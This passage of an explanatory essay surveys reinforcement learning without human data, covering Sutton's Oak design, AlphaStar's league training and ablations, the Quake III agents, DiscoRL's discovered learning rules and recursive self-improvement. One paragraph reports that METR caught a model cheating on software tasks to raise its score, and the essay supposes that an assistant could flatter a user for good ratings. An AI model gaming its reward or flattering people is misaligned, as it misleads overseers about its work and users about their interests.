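His and Javed's argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which Javed defined in a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Even with unlimited data, the agent could not represent the best policy or the exact value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each situation.

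A small agent can handle a problem too large for it to memorize. Huang and Lin put the number of legal Go positions at around 10¹⁷⁰. No network could store a separate answer for each, yet AlphaZero plays superbly by approximating. Sutton and Javed add that in the real world an approximation goes out of date, so an agent has to keep correcting it.

The robot in the corridor, for example, learned to go right because that route was worth 2.96, against 2 for the token on the left. Suppose its battery ages after training, and each of the two penalties on the right-hand route rises from 1 to 2. That route is now worth −2 − 1.8 + 4.86 = 1.06, so the robot should go left. It will always go right if engineers froze its policy at the end of training, but if it is still learning, it can discover the change as long as it sometimes tries the left.

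Laboratories normally freeze a language model's adjustable numbers before releasing it. The model can still use what it reads during a conversation, which Silver and Sutton count as a form of adaptation. But little of what it learns this way carries over to the next conversation unless developers have added a way to save it.

One difficulty in continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to overwrite what it learned before when it learns something new. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop that resets little-used parts of a network during training so that it can keep learning. He wants to apply such ideas to a system with a trillion adjustable numbers, a far more demanding test than the method has had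 so far.

Sutton outlined a design in *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Every component would keep learning. The system would also learn a separate step size for each adjustable number, which controls how far a single correction can move that number. Knowledge that had proved reliable could then stay nearly fixed while the rest changed quickly.

The agent would also develop its own abstractions, so its designers would not have to supply them. A household robot, for example, might learn to distinguish open doors from shut ones, set itself the task of opening one, learn how, and learn to predict the result. It could then treat "open the door" as a single step in a longer plan.

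Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, adds that Oak's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Many reinforcement learning systems save their experience and train on it repeatedly, which takes memory and power. Sutton and Javed want their agent to run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and hope to achieve this within five to ten years. A single chip in an AI data centre can draw 700 watts or more, so their goal is at least as speculative as anything Silver has proposed.

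Sutton said in the podcast that the world is "infinitely complex" and that any simulation of it is "like, microscopic". He also said that nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds. He was criticizing the industry's use of synthetic data, not Ineffable, but the objection applies to any company that trains agents in worlds it builds itself. Silver's agents might learn a lot about one another in a simulation without learning anything about people.

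Someone must also decide what to simulate. The Next Web points out that this brings back the human judgment Sutton warned against in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sequoia, which is funding Ineffable, has helped publicise a strong argument against the company's plan through the podcast, which Sequoia's Sonya Huang co-hosted. Huang also co-wrote the firm's announcement about Ineffable.

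### Human data at the start

Silver and Sutton both expect human data to help a system early on and hold it back later. The language-model laboratories are betting that the early help is too valuable to give up, and that reinforcement learning can remove the limits afterwards. The Go ratings support Silver's view and the mathematics results support the laboratories' view, but nobody has run a fair test on anything as broad as science. Such a test would give two systems the same computing power, one with human text and one without, and see which was ahead at the end.

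Ineffable's investors include language among the things the superlearner would rediscover. Agents that have to cooperate might well invent signals, but nothing would make those signals resemble English. Before the system could explain a discovery, people would have to teach it a human language or build a translator, and both would probably require human data. Silver could accept that without abandoning his plan, because the system would get the data only after it had done its own learning. The system might still be hard to understand. He and Sutton warned in their essay that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

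### Simulated and real worlds

Silver's company disagrees with Sutton about simulation, and to some extent with the essay that the two men wrote together. Silver and Sutton wrote that the agents that mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II in simulators, during an earlier period of reinforcement learning, "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in reality. They proposed that agents learn from long streams of real experience. For example, one agent might follow a person's sleep and exercise for months, while another ran equipment in a laboratory. Huang and Lin still call the essay Ineffable's "north star". The company's position and the essay's are compatible if Silver thinks that much richer simulators can close the gap, or if he intends to move his agents into the real world once they have learned the basics.

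How much the choice matters depends on the subject. Mathematical truths hold inside any simulator, so an agent could discover new theorems there. But a simulator's physics is whatever its programmers wrote. An agent could rediscover those laws and work out consequences that people had missed, such as a useful material whose properties follow from known equations, but it could not find out that the equations were wrong. The machine Huang and Lin imagine, which "derives the laws of physics from first principles", would need measurements from outside the simulation to correct our physics.

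Simulation has the advantage of speed. A drug trial takes months or years however clever its designer is, and Silver and Sutton suggested that such delays might naturally slow AI's self-improvement, which they counted among the safety benefits of learning from experience. Agents that learn in simulators running faster than real time would avoid much of that delay, so Ineffable can't claim this safety benefit for that part of its training.

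### Rewards when success is hard to define

Most of what people might want from a superintelligence has no clear measure of success like winning a game of Go. Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to the blogger galtay's notes on one of his talks, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. Even if he is right, someone has to choose a signal that represents what people want.

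Language-model laboratories use automatic checks to reward proofs and code, and the judgment of people or other models to reward essays and advice, so they have some kind of reward in almost every subject. Where they rely on human judgment, they also accept the ceiling that Silver and Sutton described.

Silver and Sutton's own proposal has two levels. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to improve her fitness. A neural network turns the request into a reward, perhaps by combining measurements like this:

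reward = a × hours slept + b × steps walked − c × resting heart rate

The assistant learns to increase the reward, while the user's reports of her satisfaction adjust a, b and c. If b is too large, the assistant may urge her to walk around the house at midnight, and her complaints would then reduce b. They argue that the same kind of correction could stop a badly specified goal before it did serious harm, though they concede that nothing guarantees a perfect result. Correction also depends on people noticing the problem and on the system still responding to them.

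That proposal suits an assistant or an agent in the real world, such as the one Oak Lab wants to build. But a superlearner in a simulated universe would have no human user to give it feedback. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, suggests another possibility. It argues that in a complex enough environment, an agent may need a wide range of abilities to pursue even one simple reward. For example, an animal that only has to find food must still learn to see, remember and plan.

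If that holds for science too, Ineffable could avoid defining scientific success by building a world in which agents must do something like science to prosper. The early stages would have to be easy enough for a system that starts with no knowledge.

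## What StarCraft and Quake showed about learning without human examples

Silver and the language-model laboratories disagree about whether AI needs to learn from human examples, and DeepMind ran a small experiment on that question in 2019. It trained a version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, without any human games, and that version played worse than the easiest computer opponent that comes with StarCraft. Silver, Czarnecki, Oh and Apps all co-wrote the paper that reported this. Yet DeepMind's agents for another video game, Quake III Arena, beat people without learning from any human games, and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in the same way. AI has changed a great deal since then, but these are the team's own results on learning without human examples.

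### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player collects resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to scout. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an agent has about 10²⁶ choices at each step and gets feedback on its choice only when the game ends.

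DeepMind therefore began with imitation. It trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, until the network could predict fairly well what a person would do in each situation. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. The network ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

When reinforcement learning began, the agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, however long the game took. But DeepMind kept using the human games. It penalised the agent for departing from what the imitator would have done, and often gave it a human player's opening (the first 20 units and buildings) and a bonus for following it.

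The researchers were concerned that trial and error could keep an agent from learning a better strategy. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units might do even better with aircraft, but aircraft require a long series of correct steps. If the agent builds a few and uses them badly, it loses more often than before, so it goes back to ground units. The human openings made the agent keep trying aircraft until it could use them properly.

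### Why plain self-play can go in circles

The agent also needed opponents, and copies of itself were not enough. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against a copy of itself, its three moves earn on average:

- Rock: 0.2 − 0.2 = 0
- Paper: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
- Scissors: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

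Paper earns the most, so training makes it more common. Once the agent plays paper 60% of the time, scissors earns the most by the same arithmetic, and after that rock does again. Each new version beats the one before it, so an engineer who compared only neighbouring versions would see steady progress, even though the agent has returned to where it started.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its earlier versions. If a third of them play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, every move earns zero on average, so the agent gains nothing by switching. This even mixture is also the only strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

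StarCraft has many such circles, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind tried fictitious self-play, but it still didn't produce strong agents. An agent that trains equally against every earlier version wastes most of its games on opponents it already beats.

The team's solution was to choose opponents according to how often they won. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ, where the researchers choose the exponent p. An opponent's share of the training games is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. With p at 2 and three possible opponents, the shares would be:

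| Agent's chance of beating the opponent | Weight | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

Agents never played opponents they always beat. For struggling agents, DeepMind used a different weight, x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength.

These matches took place in what DeepMind called a league. The main agents were trained to beat every other agent. They played about a third of their games against current agents and most of the rest against past versions, including some they could no longer beat. DeepMind also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses. Some played only against the current main agents, while others searched for strategies that would defeat the whole league.

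An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against most players, as long as it exposed a weakness. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to the original imitator to make them look for new tricks, so human play shaped the opposition too.

The league ran for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions of its agents. Within one of StarCraft's three races (the sides a player can choose, each with its own units), the researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. So the main agents were mostly improving rather than just changing.

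In a smaller experiment, plain self-play did better than the rock-paper-scissors example might suggest, reaching an Elo rating of 1,519, against 1,540 for the mixture of self-play and weighted opponents. But it was more prone to forgetting than the mixture, and lost more often to its own earlier versions.

### AlphaStar's matches against people

AlphaStar first became famous for two exhibition matches in December 2018. It beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, according to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019).

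The conditions favoured the program. It played one race on one map, and Wünsch had to play the same race, which he didn't play professionally. AlphaStar could also see all the visible units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use a camera, though that version had trained for only seven days.

DeepMind then built the version it described in Nature, which saw the map through a camera view, could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. It played on the game's official European server under anonymous accounts and finished above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

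Wünsch, who had joined the project as an adviser and coauthor, was rated about 6,336 at the time. AlphaStar was rated lower, at 6,275, 6,048 or 5,835 depending on the race it played, but all three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the game's top league.

The server test also didn't show how AlphaStar would perform against an opponent who had time to study it. Most of its opponents played it without knowing what it was, and the paper acknowledges that repeated play might have exposed weaknesses. Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses.

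### AlphaStar without human games

To see which parts of AlphaStar mattered, the researchers trained versions with some of them missing. These experiments were smaller than the main project. They used one map, one race and no exploiters. The ratings for the different uses of human games were:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
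| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human openings as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing rates 0 and StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, designed for beginners, rates 418. The agent without human data had learned something, but it rated far below that opponent.

The middle rows also count against a simple version of Silver's plan. If human games had only saved the agent time at the start, reinforcement learning should have greatly improved it from there. But it added only 84 points to the imitator's rating until DeepMind also made the agent stay close to human play. Using human games throughout training to decide what was worth trying added another 520. By comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating by 284 points, from 1,540 to 1,824.

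DeepMind wrote in *AlphaStar* (2019), its October post on the finished system, that even a good league would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in such a complex game without some prior knowledge. Silver led the project with Oriol Vinyals, so he knows this difficulty better than most of his critics do.

He has some reasonable answers. The version without human data trained for a limited time, using an algorithm his team had developed for agents with human data. A longer run or a better way of exploring might have changed the result. The penalty for departing from human play may also have limited how good the final AlphaStar could become. In Go, the program that learned without human games surpassed a similar program that had started with them, and the StarCraft experiments were too short to rule out the same outcome.

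AlphaStar shows that a system can start from human examples and then go well beyond them. The version trained to imitate human games ranked in the top 16% of players, and the finished program ranked in the top 0.2%. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game people had explored. If human data limited AlphaStar, the limit was far above the level of the average player whose games it had copied.

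### Quake III: rewards that evolved

An earlier DeepMind project that Silver also coauthored gives his view more support. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena. Science published the work the following year.

Each team has a base with a flag in it. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it home. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw the same kind of screen image as a human player and used a simulated game controller. Every match took place on a new map, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a route. They had no recordings of human play to copy.

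The researchers faced the problem of rare rewards at once. A match involves thousands of actions and produces one result, and an agent that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. But the game also awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Jaderberg and his colleagues let each agent have its own opinion of what those events were worth, along these lines:

internal reward = a × flags picked up + b × opponents tagged − c × flags lost + …

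The researchers trained 30 agents together. Each agent played with and against others of similar skill, using ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its own internal reward. During training, the researchers' program replaced weak agents with copies of stronger ones and made small random changes to values such as a, b and c. An agent whose values rewarded picking up flags too much and carrying them home too little would lose matches and be replaced, along with its values.

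The reward values changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag roughly doubled. A person tuning the rewards by hand would have had to anticipate these changes. The best agents with hand-tuned rewards never reached the level of strong human players.

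*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament in which 40 people played with and against the trained agents. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than pairs of people. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human teammates.

The researchers also ran a harder test than the one AlphaStar faced on the public server. Two professional games testers played the same pair of agents, looking for weaknesses, and after 12 hours of practice they still won only 25% of their games.

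Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy. They reacted to a new opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit their targets far more often. When the researchers trained new agents with a delay of 267 milliseconds, strong human players did better than before but still won only 21% of their matches, so the agents had clearly learned more than quick shooting.

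The Quake agents learned without human examples, but they still depended on human knowledge. People had designed a game in which useful events earned points, and the agents only had to learn how much each event should count. OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play, also relied on human knowledge. It beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, but according to the AlphaStar paper, its designers wrote its rewards by hand, simplified some rules and limited the choice of characters.

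The difference between Quake and StarCraft probably comes from how soon a beginner does something useful. An agent that wanders around a Quake map will sometimes tag an opponent or bump into a flag, and it can improve from there. A StarCraft beginner may have to complete a long series of building steps before an army is useful, and stopping partway may be worse than not starting.

### Starting from nothing

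*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason why starting from human examples can help. The paper pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at both ends and very wide in between, where there are countless mediocre ways to play. The paper proves that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. To keep improving, an agent needs training opponents that cover the main styles at its own level. In experiments on samples of strategies from real games, agents went in circles when they had too few opponents and almost always reached the best strategies when they had enough. Imitation lets an agent start higher up, often above the widest part, so it needs fewer opponents. A superlearner would have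 to get through the wide middle. It might also find that the top never narrows, since some games invented by game theorists require more and more strategies as skill increases. The spinning-top shape seems to be a feature of games that people enjoy, and Ineffable can't assume that its simulated worlds will have it.

AlphaZero started with only the rules, and it succeeded in three games with one design. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. But the rules of a board game are a great help, because a program can use them to work out exactly what position each move will lead to, and so examine possible moves and replies before choosing.

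*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it played against, examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for this by choosing better which moves to examine, a skill it learned entirely through self-play. This is impressive evidence for Silver's method, although every position AlphaZero considered could really arise in a game.

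AlphaStar couldn't look ahead in this way. It couldn't see everything its opponent was doing, and its designers avoided planning methods that depend on an accurate model of the game. Most practical problems are like StarCraft. Doctors, for example, have no set of rules for calculating how a patient will respond to each possible treatment. MuZero, Silver's later program, learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules, but it still had a score that measured how well it was doing.

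### Tasks with no clear winner

All of these systems learned from games with a winner or a score. The Next Web objects that nobody has shown the method working when the goal is open-ended and the reward ambiguous, which it says is true of almost every useful task. This is a good objection to Ineffable's version of the method, which doesn't start with human text. It is too broad as a criticism of reinforcement learning in general, because language-model laboratories already use reinforcement learning to improve advice and essays, though their models do start with human text.

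In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where someone can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. The recent mathematical discoveries fit this description, since a computer can check a proof. If systems trained on most of what people have written still do much better where answers are easy to check, training without that text is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

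Learning is much harder when results are difficult to check, as they are in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can test huge numbers of ideas for almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Suppose an experiment takes a month and gives the right verdict on a drug 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, a laboratory would have to repeat it about 15 times for the majority verdict to be right 95% of the time, whereas a proof checker needs only one run. Doing the experiments one after another would take more than a year, and doing them all at once would cost 15 times as much as a single experiment.

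Even an exact score can reward the wrong behaviour. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. The model's final result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. A superlearner that was very good at getting rewards would presumably also be good at finding such loopholes, and its designers would have to find them first.

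### What the Quake agents suggest about unclear rewards

The best reply on Ineffable's behalf comes from Quake. Winning matches was too remote a goal for the agents to learn from, so they developed nearer goals of their own, and their success in matches determined which of those goals survived. Silver and Sutton's imaginary fitness assistant has much the same design, with the user's satisfaction in place of winning, so the Quake agents are a working example of at least half of the proposal.

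The other half is harder. A Quake match takes five minutes and has a clear result, but a person may need months to find out whether she is fitter. She may also be wrong about the reason, and may give a good rating to an assistant that flatters her. The Quake method can work with infrequent rewards, but somebody still has to recognise success.

A less ambitious answer is to work only on problems where success is measurable and accept that this leaves some out. Vinyals has taken roughly this position at his new company, Discovery Loop, which says it will be able to solve any learning loop "with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. Its examples include better medicines and cheaper solar power. That would cover a lot of useful work, though this is a new company describing its own prospects. Unlike Ineffable, Discovery Loop intends to use frontier AI models, so the two leaders of AlphaStar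 are now making opposite choices about human data.

### Experience that a system chooses for itself

An agent can also learn a good deal without any external reward. It can predict what will happen when it acts, compare the prediction with what does happen, and look for situations where it is often wrong. Nobody has to define success, because the outcome shows whether the prediction was right. A robot that did this in the corridor would try the right-hand route because it couldn't yet predict what was there.

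In November 2026 a company called Induction Labs reported progress outside games with a model that chose its own experience. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes how the model explored a computer terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The method, which Li calls intrinsic discovery, led the model to up to five times as wide a variety of situations. The company used this experience to train a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will respond. The world model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark that had been kept out of its training.

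This is some of the most relevant recent evidence for Silver's idea that a system can produce its own useful data, but it is far from a superlearner. According to the report, the training used no human-supervised data "in that stage", which leaves open how much human data earlier stages used. A terminal also gives instant, exact replies, so it is closer to a board game than to a hospital. Beating a general-purpose model at predicting one kind of environment is also easier than beating it at work that people want done.

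Language models are also getting better at exploring unfamiliar worlds. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that tests whether an AI system can work out each game's unwritten rules through exploration. Clark writes that Fable, an Anthropic language model, showed some creative intuition. If a model that starts with human text can still investigate a world whose rules it has never read, that weakens the case for training without human text.

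Yuandong Tian, a cofounder of Recursive Superintelligence, doubts that Silver's route can go far enough. Huxiu's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), an interview on a Chinese news site, summarises his view that the pretraining foundation limits how far pure reinforcement learning can go. Tian apparently means that a lack of human text is the limit, whereas Silver thinks the text itself is. Tian has a competing company to promote, but the StarCraft experiment gives him a serious argument. However, that 2019 experiment tested a learning algorithm designed by people, and Oh has since worked with Silver on having machines design better ones.

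## Having AI discover its own learning rules

People designed the learning algorithms behind AlphaStar and the Quake agents, which determine how an agent adjusts itself after a good or bad result. Junhyuk Oh has spent years trying to get a machine to discover such algorithms itself. His strongest result is DiscoRL, which he, Silver and seven colleagues published in October 2025 under the title "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms". Kahn had this work in mind when he inferred that Ineffable would automate some of its research.

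Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) present the work as the next step in a long process in which AI has advanced as researchers replaced hand-made components with ones learned from data. The learning algorithm is itself a hand-made component.

### How a network can replace a learning rule

In the corridor example, a trip to the right earned 2.96 against an average of 2.48, so the learning algorithm made "right" more probable. A very simple hand-written rule for doing this would be:

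new probability = old probability + η × (reward earned − average reward)

The robot applies the rule to the direction it has just taken. The researcher chooses η (eta), which sets the size of the adjustment. Real algorithms are more elaborate, but people can still write them as equations.

In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces the equation. Its inputs are the agent's predictions, recent actions and recent rewards. It outputs the probability the agent should have given each action and the predictions the agent should have made, and the agent adjusts towards both.

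The meta-network starts with random settings, so at first the agents that follow it learn nothing useful. Training it takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a large population of agents act in their own environments and use the same meta-network to adjust themselves. The outer loop measures how much reward they then earn, calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have altered that reward, and changes the meta-network to increase it.

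With the simple rule above, one can do the outer loop by hand, because η is the only number to adjust. Suppose η starts at −0.1. A good trip to the right then makes the robot less likely to go right again. Its probability of doing so falls from 0.5 to 0.452, and its average reward falls to about 2.43. For any small η, the average after that first adjustment is about:

2.48 + 0.46η

A higher η therefore means more reward, so the outer loop raises it. Once η is positive, the robot starts learning to go right. But in an environment where rewards depended partly on luck, a large η would make the robot overreact to a single trip, which is one reason to train the rule in many environments at once.

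### The 2020 version

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), which Silver and Czarnecki coauthored, used the same two loops on a much smaller scale. The discovered rule, called Learned Policy Gradient, came from 15 toy environments, mostly small grids where an agent collects objects. In some of the others, the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end.

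The rule used the probability of the agent's chosen action, but not the action itself or what the agent saw, so it could train agents for games that looked nothing like the grids.

Each agent also produced 30 numbers for every situation it met, and the researchers let the outer loop determine what those numbers should predict. They later found that the process had arrived at its own version of the value function, a concept people had worked out by hand. The numbers described future rewards, and the researchers could recover the ordinary value function from them almost as accurately as from a standard method.

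In another experiment, they supplied the ordinary value function and let the outer loop discover only the rest of the rule. Training was more stable but ended with a worse rule. This modestly supports Silver's view that human ideas help a system early and hold it back later, though the comparison used toy environments.

Agents trained with the discovered rule scored above human level on 14 Atari games. But the rule still performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, and discovering it was difficult and unstable. The researchers also had to choose settings such as the learning rate by hand for each new type of environment. Most encouragingly, results on Atari improved quickly as they added more toy environments.

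Progress was slow at first. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, a 2022 paper, observed that discovered rules with little built-in structure had not yet beaten the best hand-written ones. A year later, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues noted that rules such as Oh's still did worse in environments other than those they were discovered in, and studied how the choice of training environments affected this. One of their coauthors, Gregory Farquhar, was later a joint first author of the Nature paper with Oh.

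### What DiscoRL achieved

For DiscoRL, the team replaced the toy environments with full-scale games and ran hundreds of agents in parallel. They discovered two main rules, each named after the number of environments it came from:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Tested on unfamiliar environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
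| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with levels generated by a program, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in 3D worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon adventure, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog summary of the paper, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1:

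(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

If random play earned 2 points in a game and the tester earned 30, an agent would need 390 points to reach 13.86. The overall figure is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few games with enormous scores can't dominate it. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that the comparison methods included PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm, and Silver's MuZero.

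The Next Web wrote that DiscoRL beat every existing rule on the Atari benchmark. That matches the paper, but the article doesn't mention that Disco57, the rule the agents followed, was discovered using the same 57 games, even though the agents themselves started the final test untrained. The results on unfamiliar environments are therefore better evidence that the rule is general. There, the researchers claim only that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them.

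The Next Web also wrote that agents may soon find the algorithms for advanced AI themselves, but the paper's abstract suggests that such algorithms "may soon be automatically discovered from the experiences of agents". The agents in DiscoRL only play games and learn from them, and a separate procedure written by people uses the results to improve the learning rule.

The agents' predictions were useful in ways their designers had not specified. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how undecided the agent would soon be between actions. But the full rule is a neural network, so people can't read it like an equation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) contrasts such rules with symbolic ones, which are mathematical functions that people can interpret.

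### The cost and limits of the method

According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of its 57 games, or about 34 billion in total. Anyone can then use the finished rule to train new agents without repeating the discovery.

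Much of the computing power goes into the outer loop. To calculate how a change to the rule would affect an agent's later reward, a computer has to trace the effect through every adjustment the agent made in between, and it normally stores the intermediate results. Kemaev, Calian and three colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reorganised the calculation to use less than a tenth of the memory and up to 25% less time. All five also worked on DiscoRL.

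Even with such savings, researchers usually trace the effects over only a limited number of adjustments, so they may miss a rule's benefits if those appear much later. Kemaev and his colleagues also say it is an open question whether the approach can work for networks with billions of adjustable numbers. A superlearner would probably be at least that large.

DiscoRL doesn't remove the main difficulty AlphaStar had without human games, either. The outer loop improves a rule by comparing the rewards that agents earn under different versions of it. If every agent fails completely under every version, the rewards are all the same and the loop has no basis for improving the rule. The team found that DiscoRL improved as its training environments became more numerous, varied and complex, but some would also have to be easy enough for an untrained agent to make progress.

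People also chose or designed all the games, and the game scores provided the rewards. Oh and his coauthors warned in 2020 that a discovered rule might pick up unintended biases from its training environments. If Ineffable discovers its rules in worlds it builds, its choice of worlds will influence how its agents learn as well as what they learn.

### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released Disco103 and the code for discovering new rules, so outsiders could test the method. Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared Disco103 with DQN, a much older hand-written algorithm that Silver helped develop. DQN scored higher on four of six human-designed games. On Breakout, for example, DQN averaged 9.2 points to Disco103's 1.6. Disco103 did better on Seaquest and much better on Qbert, where it averaged 874 to DQN's 409.

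Gaspard's conditions were very different from those in which the team had discovered Disco103. He used small networks and trained for 4 million steps, while the team's own Atari tests ran for 200 million. His Atari agents also received the contents of the game's memory instead of images. His result shows that a rule that does very well in one setting can do worse than an old one in another, but it doesn't contradict the Nature paper.

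Gaspard mainly wanted to see whether AI could discover a learning rule from games that nobody had designed. He used randomly generated neural networks to decide how a game changed after each action and how much reward it gave. Training on sixteen of these games produced a rule that did better than it had before training on all 26 games he tested, including the six designed by people. DQN still beat it on most of them.

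This may be the most relevant result for a company that wants to avoid human data, because it points to an almost unlimited supply of worlds for discovering learning rules. But Gaspard first discarded any game in which a hand-written algorithm couldn't learn to beat simple patterns of action, so his selection may have favoured problems that existing algorithms handle well.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in settings where several agents learn together. In a short navigation exercise, one team's score rose by 1.07. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the agent did 0.12 worse than it had before training, so its partner had been making up for its decline.

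The results were better in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm for teams, averaged 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in one another's way less often.

Disco103 came from environments where each agent learned alone, so it has no built-in way to account for how its learning affects a partner's. Ineffable would probably need to discover rules in environments with several learners to build the collaborating agents Silver has in mind.

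### Discovered rules, research agents and recursive self-improvement

The Next Web describes DiscoRL as a version of an idea "usually filed under recursive self-improvement" and Oh as one of the few people with a published result in that area. But DiscoRL automated only one part of AI research, the discovery of a learning rule. People still chose the problem, built the environments, designed the outer loop and judged whether the results were worth publishing.

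AI research agents can take over more of that work. These are usually language models that read and edit code, run experiments and decide what to try next. *DiscoGen* (2026) includes instructions for such an agent to develop a reinforcement learning algorithm using the Atari games Breakout and Freeway, with other games hidden until the final test. An automated system had improved the instructions. In one version, the recommended first step was to change the size of the game-playing network, described as the "most reliable improvement". This is ordinary engineering rather than a new theory of learning, but such work takes up much of a researcher's time.

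The large laboratories already use AI this way. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported in May that Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had developed a method that made text generation more than 20% faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent writes code to search for better algorithms.

Recursive self-improvement would go further. In this loop, which I. J. Good described, AI systems build ever better successors with little or no human help. DiscoRL doesn't do this, because the agents that Disco103 trains play games and don't design the next rule.

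Much depends on whether the gains persist. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 50% faster than the one before. After five generations, research would be about 7.6 times as fast as at the start, and it would keep accelerating. But if the gain halved each time (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), research would be about 2.3 times as fast after five generations and would never reach 2.4.

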